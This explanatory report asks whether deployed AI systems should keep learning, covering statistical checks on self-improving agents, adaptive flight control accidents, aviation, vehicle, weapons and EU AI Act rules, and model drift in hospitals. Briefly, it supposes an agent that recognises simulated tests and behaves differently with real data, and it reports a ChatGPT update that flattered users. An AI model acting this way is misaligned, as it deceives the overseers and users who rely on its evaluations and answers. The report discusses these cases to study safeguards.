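*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) combines a non-inferiority margin, an error budget and a correction for reused test tasks. In tests on reading and programming tasks, when an agent kept every change that raised its score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted changes actually made it worse. The paper's method reduced this to 2.78% and also achieved the largest average improvement of the methods compared. The method limits the share of bad changes among those accepted, so it can allow more risk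 after many approvals. The proof assumes that reuse inflates scores by no more than an amount the user chooses beforehand, and the guarantee is lost if the user sets that amount too low.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets the stricter goal that, with a chosen probability, every accepted change is a real improvement. In experiments, its method cut the share of false improvements to zero, from as much as 20.7% under other methods, with almost no loss in final performance. But *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that general guarantees about learning survive only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of the models an agent can turn itself into, so it recommends a cap on complexity as well as a margin. A change to an agent can also alter the conditions in which the agent is later judged. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*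 (2026) corrects for this but offers no proof that its combination of methods is safe.

Fresh test data would avoid the problem of reuse. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) generates such data by simulation for agents that make statistical decisions, such as whether a generic drug delivers the same dose as the original. The researchers freeze each proposed version, simulate new studies in which the correct answer is "no", and count how often the agent says "yes". The version goes into use only if its false positive rate is reliably below a limit of about 4.5% in every scenario. Because the studies are simulated, the correct answers are known immediately.

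Their error budget allows at most a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a version above that limit. They reserve a fifth of this for checking the reference method and divide the rest among the updates, with about 0.24% for the first and 0.0024% for the tenth. Such small shares are practical because simulated cases are easy to produce in large numbers. By their formula, with a modest number of scenarios, approving an update whose error rate is one percentage point below the limit takes about 24,000 simulated studies per scenario for the first update and about 58,000 for the hundredth. Few hospitals could collect that many real cases for every update.

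Sun and colleagues had a language model propose ten updates in each of 20 runs. Without checks, the false positive rate reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for a second agent, which decided whether to launch product features. The second agent's rate reached up to 81.7% under a rule that accepted any update that improved its detection of useful features, because an agent that approves more features will also approve more of the useful ones. With the new method, neither agent's rate exceeded 4.5%, and the agents kept 82% and 96% of the detection ability that the best valid updates would have given them.

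The agents' memory is frozen while a version is in use, so lessons from one study can affect later decisions only through a new version that passes the test. The proof also assumes that real studies resemble the simulated ones and that the agent can't tell them apart. An agent that could recognise a simulation might behave well in every test but differently with real data, and running more simulated studies would not reveal this.

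## Do rules for aircraft, cars, weapons and EU high-risk AI allow learning in service?

Rules for aircraft, cars, weapons and EU high-risk AI rarely forbid learning in service outright. The US aviation regulator has no settled method for showing that a system that learns in flight is safe. Vehicle rules are written for software that changes in identifiable versions. The US military requires new tests when learning changes a weapon. Of these, only the EU's AI Act expressly provides for systems that continue to learn, as long as the maker determines the changes beforehand.

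### The X-15 accident

Aircraft had control systems that adjusted themselves long before modern machine learning. One, the MH-96, flew on the third X-15, an experimental rocket plane operated by NASA and the US Air Force.

A flight control system of this kind compares the motion the pilot wants with the aircraft's actual motion, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The gain determines how far it moves them for a given difference. In the thin air at high altitude the surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high. In denser air the same gain would make the system overreact. Pilots of the first two X-15s selected the gain themselves, but the MH-96 set it automatically.

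On November 15, 1967, about a minute after launch, an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot, Michael Adams, drifted off heading without noticing and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin, but the MH-96 then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, this kept the system from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The control surfaces swung back and forth to the ends of their travel. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

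The accident board concluded that Adams went off course because he was distracted, misread the instruments and possibly had vertigo, and that the MH-96 then caused the break-up. Its two main recommendations, neither of which concerned adaptive control, were to show the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for vertigo.

NASA reviewed the accident again decades later. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, review team members Barshi, Statler and Orr put more of the blame on the people and equipment around the pilot. Managers had not required environmental tests of the experiment, and ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked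 good despite clear signs of malfunction.

They also found that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and that its design allowed a failure in the system to interfere with the pilot's control. Switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillations, but the evidence suggests that Adams, who was under an extremely high workload, forgot to do so. A manual override is therefore a weak safeguard if the operator has to use it while dealing with other problems.

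The X-15 is only a distant precedent for machine learning. The MH-96 adjusted its gains to current conditions by a rule its designers had written, rather than by training on data. The accident shows that automatic adjustment can become unstable in conditions the system handles badly, but it is little evidence of what happens when a system learns the wrong thing from experience. NASA did not reject adaptive control after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive control system for the Space Launch System, a large modern rocket, that borrows concepts from the X-15's.

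### A neural network that learned in flight

NASA later tested something closer to online learning on a modified F-15 fighter. To keep the aircraft controllable after damage or a failure, a neural network ran alongside the ordinary control system and corrected it during flight, using the difference between the aircraft's intended and actual motion. Handling such emergencies is one of the strongest cases for learning in service, because engineers can't collect training data in advance on every way an aircraft might break.

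*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that in the earlier flights the network could improve performance when simulated damage made the aircraft unstable, but gave little or no improvement when a control surface failed. The system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections make the aircraft's swings worse.

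The oscillations probably arose partly because the pilot and the network were both correcting the same error, and each changed the conditions the other was responding to. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment had similar difficulty when their adviser's errors changed, but they had dozens of rounds to adjust, while a pilot may have only seconds. Burken and colleagues later tested modified versions of the network, so NASA treated the oscillations as an engineering problem to solve.

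### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) separates "learned AI", which is "static in the operating environment", from "learning AI", which is "dynamic in the operating environment". These terms are close to the medical terms "locked" and "adaptive". The FAA avoided "online" and "offline" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection.

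A company can periodically retrain learned AI on data recorded in flight, but each new version has to go through safety assurance, which means showing that its risks are acceptable. The FAA recognises that this limits how often a company can release updates. It also sees an advantage in collecting the data, which can reveal faults in the current version and show how urgently it needs correcting.

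The FAA writes that with learning AI "it is not possible to qualify each version", so a safety case would have to cover the learning itself. The case might have to include checks within the learning process, continuous monitoring or repeated certification, and the FAA thinks new regulations may be necessary. The agency is concerned that a system could learn something inaccurate, or something true only in unusual conditions, and become less safe than the version the agency approved.

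The roadmap sets out plans and principles and does not ban learning in flight, but it gives methods for assuring learning AI "a lower priority". The FAA expected harmonised methods for safety-critical learned AI to be possible in three to five years, but expected learning AI to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. A manufacturer could still propose a learning system, but it would have to develop its own method of showing that the system is safe.

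The low priority makes sense because even a locked neural network is hard to certify. In conventional aviation software, engineers can trace each detailed requirement to a higher one, and eventually to something the aircraft has to do. They can't trace thousands of learned weights this way. Until regulators know how to approve one fixed network, they have little basis for approving a process that produces new ones.

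Accountability is another reason. The FAA's distinction depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm, and the agency holds designers responsible for how their systems perform. If an autopilot changed after delivery because of the routes one airline flew, the designer would be responsible for behaviour it had not chosen or examined.

The agency is more relaxed where a mistake would do less harm. It suggests gaining experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones before using it on passenger flights. It also mentions maintenance software that compares a real component with a computer model of it, and notes that AI could do this more thoroughly if it "is allowed to learn over time". A false alarm from such software might lead to an unnecessary inspection, and a mechanic can check the part before anyone flies.

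### Europe's aviation rules and the industry standard

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. It published its first proposal in November 2025, with general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet issued its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular parts of aviation.

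EASA's earlier guidance seems to be written for models that developers train offline and fix before approval. The latest draft of its concept paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", where no person need be present. Neither addition permits a system to learn in service. A developer can train a system by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before installing it, and a highly automated aircraft can run entirely on locked software.

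A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, rules out learning in service more explicitly. Its draft standard would give manufacturers an agreed process for developing machine learning for aircraft and air traffic control. The first edition is limited to "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", meaning locked models that learned from labeled examples, according to a committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The committee lists "preventing online learning" among the ways the standard limits risk.

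The first edition also excludes the most critical functions. Aviation engineers grade a function by how bad its failure could be, from no effect on safety through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. The draft covers functions only up to major, so a manufacturer couldn't use it for a network whose failure might bring down an airliner, even if the network were locked.

The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A model that changes after every flight fits neither category, because its qualification applies to an earlier version. This limits the standard's scope but is not a law. A company outside that scope would still lose the main benefit of a standard, which is a method that regulators already know.

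The committee originally planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026, and a report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. The listed topics do not include online learning.

### Cars

Many countries, including those of the EU, approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers may sell it, and manufacturers must then build every vehicle to match the approved type. UN Regulation No. 156 extends this system to software updates. It defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version" and counts a change in configuration parameters as an update.

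The manufacturer must be able to identify each version and, before releasing an update, must assess whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or go into a safe state.

The regulation suits periodic retraining, in which the whole fleet can receive each new driving model as a numbered version. It is a poor fit for a car that retrains itself on its owner's journeys. The change in weights would look like a change in parameters, but there would be no update package, new version number or assessment beforehand. If each car learned separately, a million cars of one approved type would soon contain a million different models.

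UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also requires the car to record events such as the system switching on or asking the driver to take over, and investigators must be able to tell which software was present at the time. This helps with incidents that nobody can replay, but a car that learns in use could meet the purpose of the rule only by saving its weights very often.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also requires manufacturers to report on safety in service. Together, these rules leave learning in service outside the ordinary approval process, though none explicitly forbids it. They leave more room for small adjustments that don't affect an approved system, such as learning which route a driver prefers.

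### Weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". After a weapon has completed its initial operational tests, any further change, including a change in its operating state that results from machine learning, requires new testing to make sure that its critical safety features still work.

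The directive therefore permits learning on the condition that someone tests the result. For a weapon that learns between missions, this resembles periodic retraining. The condition is almost impossible to meet if the weapon learns during a mission, because nobody can run new tests while it is searching for targets. The directive therefore seems to have much the same effect as a ban on learning during missions, although it doesn't state one.

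In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) went further, recommending that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The criterion is predictability, so a locked weapon could fail it and a weapon with narrowly limited learning might meet it. But a weapon that changes how it selects targets after its last test would have great difficulty meeting it, since its users would be relying on predictions about an earlier version.

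UN talks in Geneva have produced less specific commitments. In 2019 the countries taking part endorsed eleven guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons and risk assessment is part of design, testing and deployment. The principles aren't binding and don't mention learning in service.

Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, many countries must already review whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. Learning could undermine that review as it undermines a safety test. If a weapon later learned to treat a different kind of vehicle as a target, the review would not have covered that behaviour. Enemies would also have a reason to mislead such a system, and they would be far more determined than the trolls who wrote to BlenderBot 3.

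### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who qualifies for public benefits. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Act does not require high-risk systems to be locked, and its definition of an AI system covers systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment".

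Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, meaning "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations".

Suppose that software ranks 100 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, A and B, and slightly favours A. An employer interviews the top 50, of whom 30 are from A and 20 from B, and hires a fifth of the interviewees from each group, six from A and four from B. If the software learns from the share of all applicants who were hired, A's applicants will appear 50% more likely to succeed, and the software will favour them more strongly in the next round. If it learns from the share of interviewees who were hired, the two groups will appear equal. A provider that chose the second measure would go some way towards meeting Article 15(4).

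The article's wording fits this example better than the feedback loop in intensive care, where the model's warnings were accurate and unbiased, though a regulator might call the resulting records biased. A provider that read the article narrowly could miss the intensive care loop, which is the more dangerous of the two.

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn in service, changes "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" are not substantial modifications as long as the technical documentation describes them.

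In the recruitment example, the provider could document that the software will adjust its weights every week within stated limits, and explain how accuracy and fairness will stay within the required range. Weekly changes inside those limits would need no new assessment. If the software began to use a kind of data that the plan didn't cover, and this affected its compliance, the provider would have to repeat the assessment. The same would apply if the provider had assessed the software only for hiring but then started selling it for deciding whom to dismiss.

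This resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but with weaker outside control. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can write the plan, judge whether the plan is good enough and later decide whether a change falls within it, without an outside body examining the plan before release. The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be, so a vague one could permit a great deal of learning. Market authorities can investigate afterwards, but by then the system may have changed many times.

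Providers also have more time to prepare than the Act first gave them. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest.

The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and it applies to aircraft and cars mainly through the laws specific to them. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency's rulemaking responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15, which sets a requirement on feedback loops in learning systems, but not Article 43, which contains the exception that makes such systems practical. Aviation rules therefore have to take account of the requirement but don't automatically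 include the exception.

### Why the fields differ

Regulators in all four fields worry that the system in use will differ from the one that was checked, but they emphasise different consequences. In aviation, the designer must be able to show that the system is safe and is accountable if it isn't. Vehicle authorities need to know which software is in which car. In weapons policy, the main concern is that the people who use force can foresee its effects. The AI Act's specific rule on learning addresses self-reinforcing bias.

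These concerns call for different remedies. If a car saved a copy of its model after every change, investigators could identify the software involved in a crash, so better record-keeping could remove much of the concern about cars. The same records would not help a commander predict what a weapon will do next. In aviation, they would solve only part of the problem, because they would help to explain an accident, but passengers need evidence of safety before take-off.

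The consequences of an error also explain part of the difference. Recruitment software can treat thousands of people unfairly, but a provider can often detect the pattern and correct later decisions. An error in flight may destroy the aircraft before anyone can correct it. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its first oscillations. The AI Act's more permissive approach is easier to defend for harms that someone can notice and reverse, though many rejected applicants will never learn that a changing model was the reason.

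## What does freezing a system cost?

A locked model's answers often get worse as the world changes. Hospital models tend to keep ranking patients in roughly the right order but misjudge the size of each patient's risk, and staff can overlook this error for years. In one large hospital simulation, monthly retraining prevented nearly all of the loss in performance. In another comparison, learning from every example did better than retraining, but that comparison assumed that the right answer always arrives immediately.

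### Two ways to go out of date

Data drift can mean a change in the inputs or a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives a clinical example of each. When a laboratory installs new instruments, its measurements may shift even though the patients are no different. When doctors adopt new treatment guidelines, patients may have different outcomes from earlier patients with the same measurements. Engineers may be able to correct the first problem by converting the new readings to the old scale. Correcting the second requires data on how patients fare under the new guidelines, and those data take time to collect.

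Both changes can happen together. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The formula stayed the same, so the average prediction could rise only because the patients' characteristics had changed in ways that used to mean higher risk. Since the death rate fell anyway, the relation between those characteristics and death must have changed too. A surgeon who trusted the formula at the end of the period would have overestimated the average risk almost threefold, and might have turned away patients who would have survived.

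### How quickly do frozen models decay?

EuroSCORE's predictions were no longer well calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will have the outcome. A model can lose calibration while its AUC, which measures only how well it ranks patients by risk, stays the same.

Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, tested seven types of model that predicted kidney injury or death among patients in US veterans' hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well but lost calibration. The kidney models were trained on data from patients admitted in 2003. Over the next nine years, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

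Models decay outside medicine too. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried four types of model on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data and tested it at randomly chosen later dates. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers deliberately excluded data with abrupt changes. Some models stayed accurate for years and others failed suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a good first year, while a simple linear model remained accurate. I would not apply the 91% to other fields, since 26 of the 32 datasets concerned flight delays or share prices. *High Time for Pathology AI* also warns against treating it as a rate for AI tools in pathology.

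*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered them. One predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.80 before release, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69 over the same periods. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the model exaggerates the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients. A hospital that checked only the AUC would have seen little sign of the problem in the first six months.

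Changes in patient demographics explained little of this decline. Calibration was worse when inputs were missing or late, for example because laboratory results were not ready when the model ran. These are correlations from four systems, but they suggest that a model's performance can decline because of how staff record data, even if the patients stay the same.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses six years of records from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia to test a model that estimates each child's chance of admission. The sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. Without updates, the forecast was wrong by an average of 2.7 beds a day in 2019 and 10.6 in 2024, when the hospital was admitting about 38 children a day. It predicted too few admissions,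 so managers who relied on it would have run short of beds. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks children by their chance of admission, fell only from 0.852 to 0.799.

### Few medical devices get retrained

In *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024), Wu, Wu and colleagues searched the FDA's public records up to July 2023 for updates to 416 AI devices. They estimated that makers had updated about 20% of devices by the age of two years, but had retrained only about 1.4% on new data. In total, the records showed updates to 101 devices and retraining for six. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new prediction task, as when one company extended a program that finds wrist fractures to cover ankles and elbows. Wu and colleagues suggest that companies gain more from adding a feature they can advertise than from improving the original model.

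The true rate of retraining is probably higher. Some makers described improvements to their algorithms only vaguely, and these could include retraining. The method also finds only updates that led to a new submission, so it misses retraining that a maker judged too minor to need one. The data end just as the FDA was authorising the first change control plans, but few later devices have such a plan, so I doubt the rate has changed much.

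A frozen model can also be poorly suited to a hospital from the first day it is used there. Wu and colleagues trained models to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays from three US hospitals: Stanford, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested each model at the other two hospitals, retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from the new hospital, and tested it again at both.

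| Trained at | Retrained for | AUC at the new hospital, before and after | AUC at the original hospital, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.830, 0.867 | 0.853, 0.688 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.823, 0.835 | 0.853, 0.632 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.799, 0.821 | 0.878, 0.717 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.782, 0.850 | 0.878, 0.610 |
| NIH | Stanford | 0.727, 0.809 | 0.835, 0.739 |
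| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.645, 0.883 | 0.835, 0.691 |

Retraining improved performance at the new hospital every time, by an average of 0.075, but reduced it at the original hospital by more than twice as much. This is a serious problem for a maker that wants to sell the same model everywhere, but much less of one if each hospital has its own copy, which Wu and colleagues want regulators to consider allowing. The maker could lock each copy after testing it, so a model can be adapted to a hospital without learning in use, though the maker would have to test and keep track of many versions.

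### The case for learning that never stops

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They are concerned with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward, a number that measures how well its actions turned out. Developers usually train such a system, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance becomes unacceptable, which Behdin and colleagues call "train-then-fix". They give four reasons why a frozen system will fall behind:

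- **Its own actions change its surroundings.** When the ride-hailing company Lyft sends a driver across town, that driver is no longer available to passengers nearby.
- **The surroundings change for other reasons**, such as the seasons, wear in a machine or a shift in the market.
- **People change what they want from it**, for instance when a company adopts new safety rules.
- **New situations arise** that did not occur in training.

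A system can safely stop learning if it has found the best possible strategy, like a checkers program that has completely solved the game. But most systems are much simpler than the world they work in, so any fixed strategy will be wrong in some situations, and they do best by continually adjusting to their current situation. If rewards keep arriving after release, a frozen system can't learn from them, and its users put up with declining performance until someone retrains it. Behdin and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. A frozen controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning copes with the growing friction.

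Some commercial systems learn from use. In 2021 Lyft introduced a system that learns from the results of its own matches between drivers and passengers, and it brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers as they work, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions they accept. Its developers take 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one. With this training, Cursor Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

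These examples show that learning from users can be useful, but not that it has to be continuous. Cursor releases distinct versions, so by the definitions used here it retrains periodically at very short intervals, and it could test each version before release. Neither company's result compares continuous learning with less frequent retraining on the same data. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining counts as continual learning if the system decides when to do it. They object to making the system wait for a person's decision, but where mistakes are dangerous, safety depends largely on that decision.

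Behdin and colleagues reply that frozen systems are not safe either, because they decay or need human intervention that brings its own risks. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version in case the learning goes wrong. Their point about frozen systems seems right to me, and the evidence from hospitals supports it. But they acknowledge that their argument also depends on a reward developers can trust, and they count clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable. When Meta trained its chatbot on users' Love reactions, the reactions increased as intended, but the chatbot's safety scores fell.

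### Outdated knowledge and repeated mistakes

Most companies that make large language models train them on a fixed dataset and release a new model every few months. Between releases, the model's weights contain nothing about recent events. A coding assistant may recommend a function that a software library has since removed, and the answer will be worded as confidently as a correct one.

A frozen model also repeats its mistakes. If a user corrects it, the correction helps only while it remains in the text that the model is working from, and the next user gets the original error. Suppose that an assistant with 400 million requests a day makes a particular mistake in one request out of 10,000. That is 40,000 times a day, or 3.6 million times if the next model arrives in 90 days. If a corrected version arrived after two hours, the mistake would occur about 3,300 times. (In practice, the new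 version might not fix the mistake, and might introduce others.)

Developers can ease both problems without changing the weights by letting the model search the web or read notes from earlier sessions. This works well for facts that someone has written down. It is less clear that it can replace learning a skill from experience. Behdin and colleagues consider it an open question whether a model that can use only a limited amount of text at a time can learn enough this way.

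### How much does retraining recover?

Some frozen models lose little performance over time. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* compares three versions of a model on patients from 2023: the original, trained on data up to 2021, a fully retrained version, and one updated incrementally with data from 2022. All three performed about equally well, probably because rates of resistance had hardly changed.

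Where decay is serious, regular retraining can prevent most of it. At Perth Children's Hospital, the researchers compared nine retraining schedules with the version they never updated. The table shows the average error over five years for seven of the ten options.

| Retraining | Average error, beds per day |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
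| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

Monthly retraining achieved 97% of the improvement that weekly retraining did, and even yearly retraining achieved about 70%. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead researchers, examined a general hospital in the Perth area. The average error there was 7.4 beds a day without updates and between 4 and 4.5 with retraining every three or six months. The error still grew over the years on both schedules. Each retraining used all the data back to 2016, so recent patients may have had too little influence.

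Neither study tested online learning, but *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) did. Dasari ran the same data streams through models that never changed, models that could be retrained up to 5, 10 or 20 times (some used fewer), and models that also learned from every example. Partway through each stream, the relation between inputs and right answers changed. The table gives the average accuracy after the change.

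| Method | Artificial data | Network attacks | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 50.5% | 28.7% | 48.9% |
| Retrained on a schedule | 65.8% | 84.4% | 70.4% |
| Retrained when errors passed a threshold | 61.1% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Retrained when a statistical test detected drift | 58.1% | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Updated after every example, never retrained | 77.4% | 96.0% | 71.5% |

Online learning performed best on all three, and adding retraining to it made no practical difference. This is the best evidence I know of that freezing a model makes it perform worse and that periodic retraining doesn't fully fix this. But the conditions favoured online learning. The model was simple and linear, and it received the right answer immediately after every prediction, whereas a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. Nobody was supplying false answers. Dasari also imposed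 artificial changes on the real data, which helps explain how a frozen model could do much worse than guessing. Even so, on loans the advantage over scheduled retraining was only about one percentage point.

Other models can give the opposite result. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) uses recordings of human movement to compare incremental updating with retraining on a suitable amount of new data. For a small neural network, the average squared error was about 413 with incremental updating and 7 with retraining. For two other types of model, incremental updating produced two to four times as much error as retraining.

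### Updates that do harm

Retraining can also be worse than doing nothing if the maker has too little new data. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) tested this on a model that predicts which patients will die within a year of a lung transplant. The model was trained on operations from 2007 to 2009, and the researchers simulated updating it every three months from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter added about 456 new patients, about 60 of whom died.

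Re-estimating all 15 of the model's parameters from a single quarter's patients gave an AUC of 0.570, compared with 0.603 for the original model. The calibration slope was 0.02 instead of 0.79, so patients with a high predicted risk were hardly more likely to die than those with a low predicted risk. The re-estimated model had overfitted to chance patterns in each small group of patients. Refitting it every two years, on eight times as much data, avoided most of this problem.

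Changing only the constant in the formula, which raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk together, worked much better, because 60 deaths are enough to estimate one number reasonably well. On a measure of the gap between predicted and actual deaths, where lower is better, the original model scored 291, quarterly refitting 358, and quarterly adjustment of the constant 29. A maker with few new cases may therefore do best to adjust one number often and refit the whole model rarely. But *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* notes that no single method was best across earlier comparisons, and that the choice depended partly on the amount of new data.

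### Noticing the decay

A maker can retrain on a schedule or wait for signs of drift, and the evidence is mixed on which is better. In Dasari's tests, a schedule usually worked better. Models that retrained when errors passed a threshold used up most of the retraining they were allowed on chance fluctuations before the real change came, and a statistical test for drift often missed gradual changes. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found little difference between the two approaches, though both generally did better than a frozen model. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that when correct answers arrive late, software that learned when to retrain did better than a fixed schedule with the same number of updates.

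Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, also found an advantage in waiting for drift before updating a model. During the COVID-19 pandemic, their model for predicting deaths at seven Toronto hospitals worked better when drift triggered its updates than when it was updated at fixed intervals or locked. The drift detector compared the model's outputs for recent and earlier patients, so it didn't need data on outcomes. It picked up changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, which had reduced the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a third test. Training for too long on the new data made the model lose what it had learned before.

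Missing and late inputs can also give early warning. In Kopanitsa's study, staff could see these problems immediately, but confirmed diagnoses took two to eight weeks. Retraining may be the wrong response to such problems. If laboratory results start arriving late, the hospital would do better to fix the delay than to train a model to work without them. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain.

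Hospitals have little practical guidance on any of this. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, many reviews recommend monitoring, but the field has no settled standards for what to measure, what result should prompt action and who is responsible. The review also notes that the evidence for automated retraining comes largely from simulations and old records. The same is true of the studies in Perth and Toronto.

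On September 30, 2025, the FDA, which had by then authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, asked for public comments on how they perform in real use. *Request for Comments* (Newberger, 2025) reports that the request covered "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift". RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists the request's six areas: performance measures, evaluation methods, sources of data after sale, triggers for a response, human-AI interaction, and user experience. The FDA acknowledged that makers mostly assess their devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict well how a device will behave as conditions change.

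## How does industry update models without learning on every use?

Most companies update a model by retraining it periodically. They release each new version to a growing share of users and keep the old one in case they need to revert. Some companies repeat this cycle every few months and others several times a day, while a few advertising and recommendation systems learn almost continuously. The cycle is good at catching common failures, but it often misses rare ones, and it misses any harm that nobody measures. In April 2025, for example, a ChatGPT update passed OpenAI's tests but then flattered users so much that the company withdrew it.

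### From logged data to a new version

*Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a simple form of the cycle. A system called LEAP predicts how fast a training job will run on different hardware, so a company can choose where to run it. LEAP records the speed of every job it places. Each night, software trains a new model on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, and tests it on the most recent day, which it leaves out of the training data. The new model becomes a numbered file that nobody can alter. The live system loads whichever file a pointer refers to, so the company releases a version by moving the pointer. It could undo the release by moving the pointer back, as long as it hasn't deleted the old file.

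LEAP gets its labels for free because the right answer is how fast the job ran, but other companies have to pay for theirs. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models for uses such as chatbots, self-driving vehicles and finance. Several of the engineers' employers had set up teams of annotators or hired outside workers to label live data. One hired freelancers to label about 20 examples a day. Labelers often disagreed, and somebody had to settle the disagreements. At one company, feedback always arrived at least two weeks late, so a model could have been failing for two weeks before anyone knew.

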